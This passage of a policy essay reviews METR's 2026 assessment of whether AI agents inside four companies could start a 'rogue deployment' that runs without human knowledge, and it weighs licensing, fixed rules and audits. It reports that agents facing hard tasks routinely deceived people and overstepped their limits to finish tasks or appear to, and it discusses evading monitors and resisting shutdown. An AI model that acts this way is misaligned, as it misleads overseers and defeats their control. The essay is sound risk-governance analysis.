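When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it mostly judged an argument the company had written. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 came out of its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For that report, METR chose the questions, gathered evidence from all four companies and wrote the argument itself.

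METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its work on whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR divided the problem into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether they would succeed despite the safeguards.

To measure ability, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also asked the companies how they used agents internally. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

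On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

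This conclusion is more useful than a rating of "low" because it specifies what would have stopped the agents. Learning that an investigation would have worked gives little reassurance to a company that never investigates, but the company can respond by practising an investigation and a shutdown and timing both.

An assessor who builds the case can also ask questions that the developer left out. According to Cotra, no company's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. A model can also do damage inside a company long before any customer uses it, and METR thinks that, at least for misalignment, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes on sale.

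The approach still requires trust. METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR can also become attached to its own argument, as any writer of a safety case can, so another team should review METR's case as critically as METR reviews Anthropic's. And because the companies took part voluntarily, an alarming conclusion would not have obliged them to act.

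METR has since turned the approach into a proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It recommends studying a developer's internal incidents and asking whether the developer's training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. An assessor would also examine whether internal agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

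The cost is modest for an industry of this size. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of three main workstreams in 2026: capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. If four companies split the $15 million total, each would pay less than $4 million. METR refuses payment from them, however, so donors would have to cover it. The money would also fund research that other assessors could use.

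### Fixed rules, licences and combinations

Fixed minimum controls suit hazards that people already understand. For example, a rule could require a developer to run its pathogen filter on every service that offers a dangerous model, and to send test requests through each service every day. The daily tests would have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap almost immediately if the list of services had been complete. An inspector could check compliance without knowing much biology, and the test requests would cost very little.

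The usual objections to prescriptive rules still apply. Such rules are also harder to write for misaligned models, because researchers do not yet know which controls will keep working. A few basic requirements seem safe enough to prescribe, such as keeping complete logs of what internal agents do and having a person investigate alarms.

Under licensing, a developer could not release a model until an official approved the release. Offshore operators already face a similar rule, since their regulator has to approve their safety cases. Illinois requires a developer to justify its risk controls in writing and hire an auditor, but no official has to approve the justification before a release.

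The main drawbacks of licensing are the need for specialists and the delay. METR spent about six person-months on one question at one company. If a licensing body put the same effort into each of four kinds of risk for every major model, and six developers each released four such models a year, it would need 6 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 576 person-months a year, or 48 full-time specialists. At $500,000 each, they would cost $24 million a year. A government could easily afford that, but it might struggle to find 48 suitable people who don't already work for a developer.

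Delay could cost developers more. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue lost a tenth of its sales during a three-month wait for a licence, the delay would cost it about $12.5 million. A licence for public release would also come too late for the danger METR investigated, which arises when a company uses a model internally. To cover that danger, a licensing scheme would have to require permission before the company gave the model's agents access to its own systems.

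Most advocates of reform combine several of these approaches.

| Combination | Who proposes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for familiar hazards, with the developer's own plan for the rest | Coglianese and Crum | Officials must keep the rules up to date |
| Private auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Audit fees and a new oversight body |
| More published evidence, then common standards for every developer | Cotra | Some lost trade secrets, and a wait for the standards |
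| A risk case that the regulator or operator writes and maintains | Haddon-Cave, for military aircraft | Enough experts to write the argument without relying on the manufacturer |

The "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. This would give developers a commercial reason to accept audits before any law required them. It would put less pressure on a developer that sells little to governments, or that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use.

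Haddon-Cave's solution addresses self-justification most directly, but it transfers badly to frontier AI. The Royal Air Force flew and maintained its Nimrods, so its staff knew things about them that the manufacturer did not. No government has comparable experience of running a frontier model that a company has never released. METR's work inside four companies is the nearest practical substitute, and a law could give such a team a right of entry so that its access doesn't depend on each company's goodwill.

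Cotra wants common standards across the industry, including internationally, because the science is too immature for each company's claims to be worth verifying. Setting standards before verifying claims makes sense, but developers will keep training models while researchers gather the evidence those standards need. Lawmakers could meanwhile require developers to report incidents in a common format, keep logs of their internal agents, and admit an outside team twice a year. A developer could comply with all three and still have an unsafe model, but the people writing the standards would at least have records from every company to work from.
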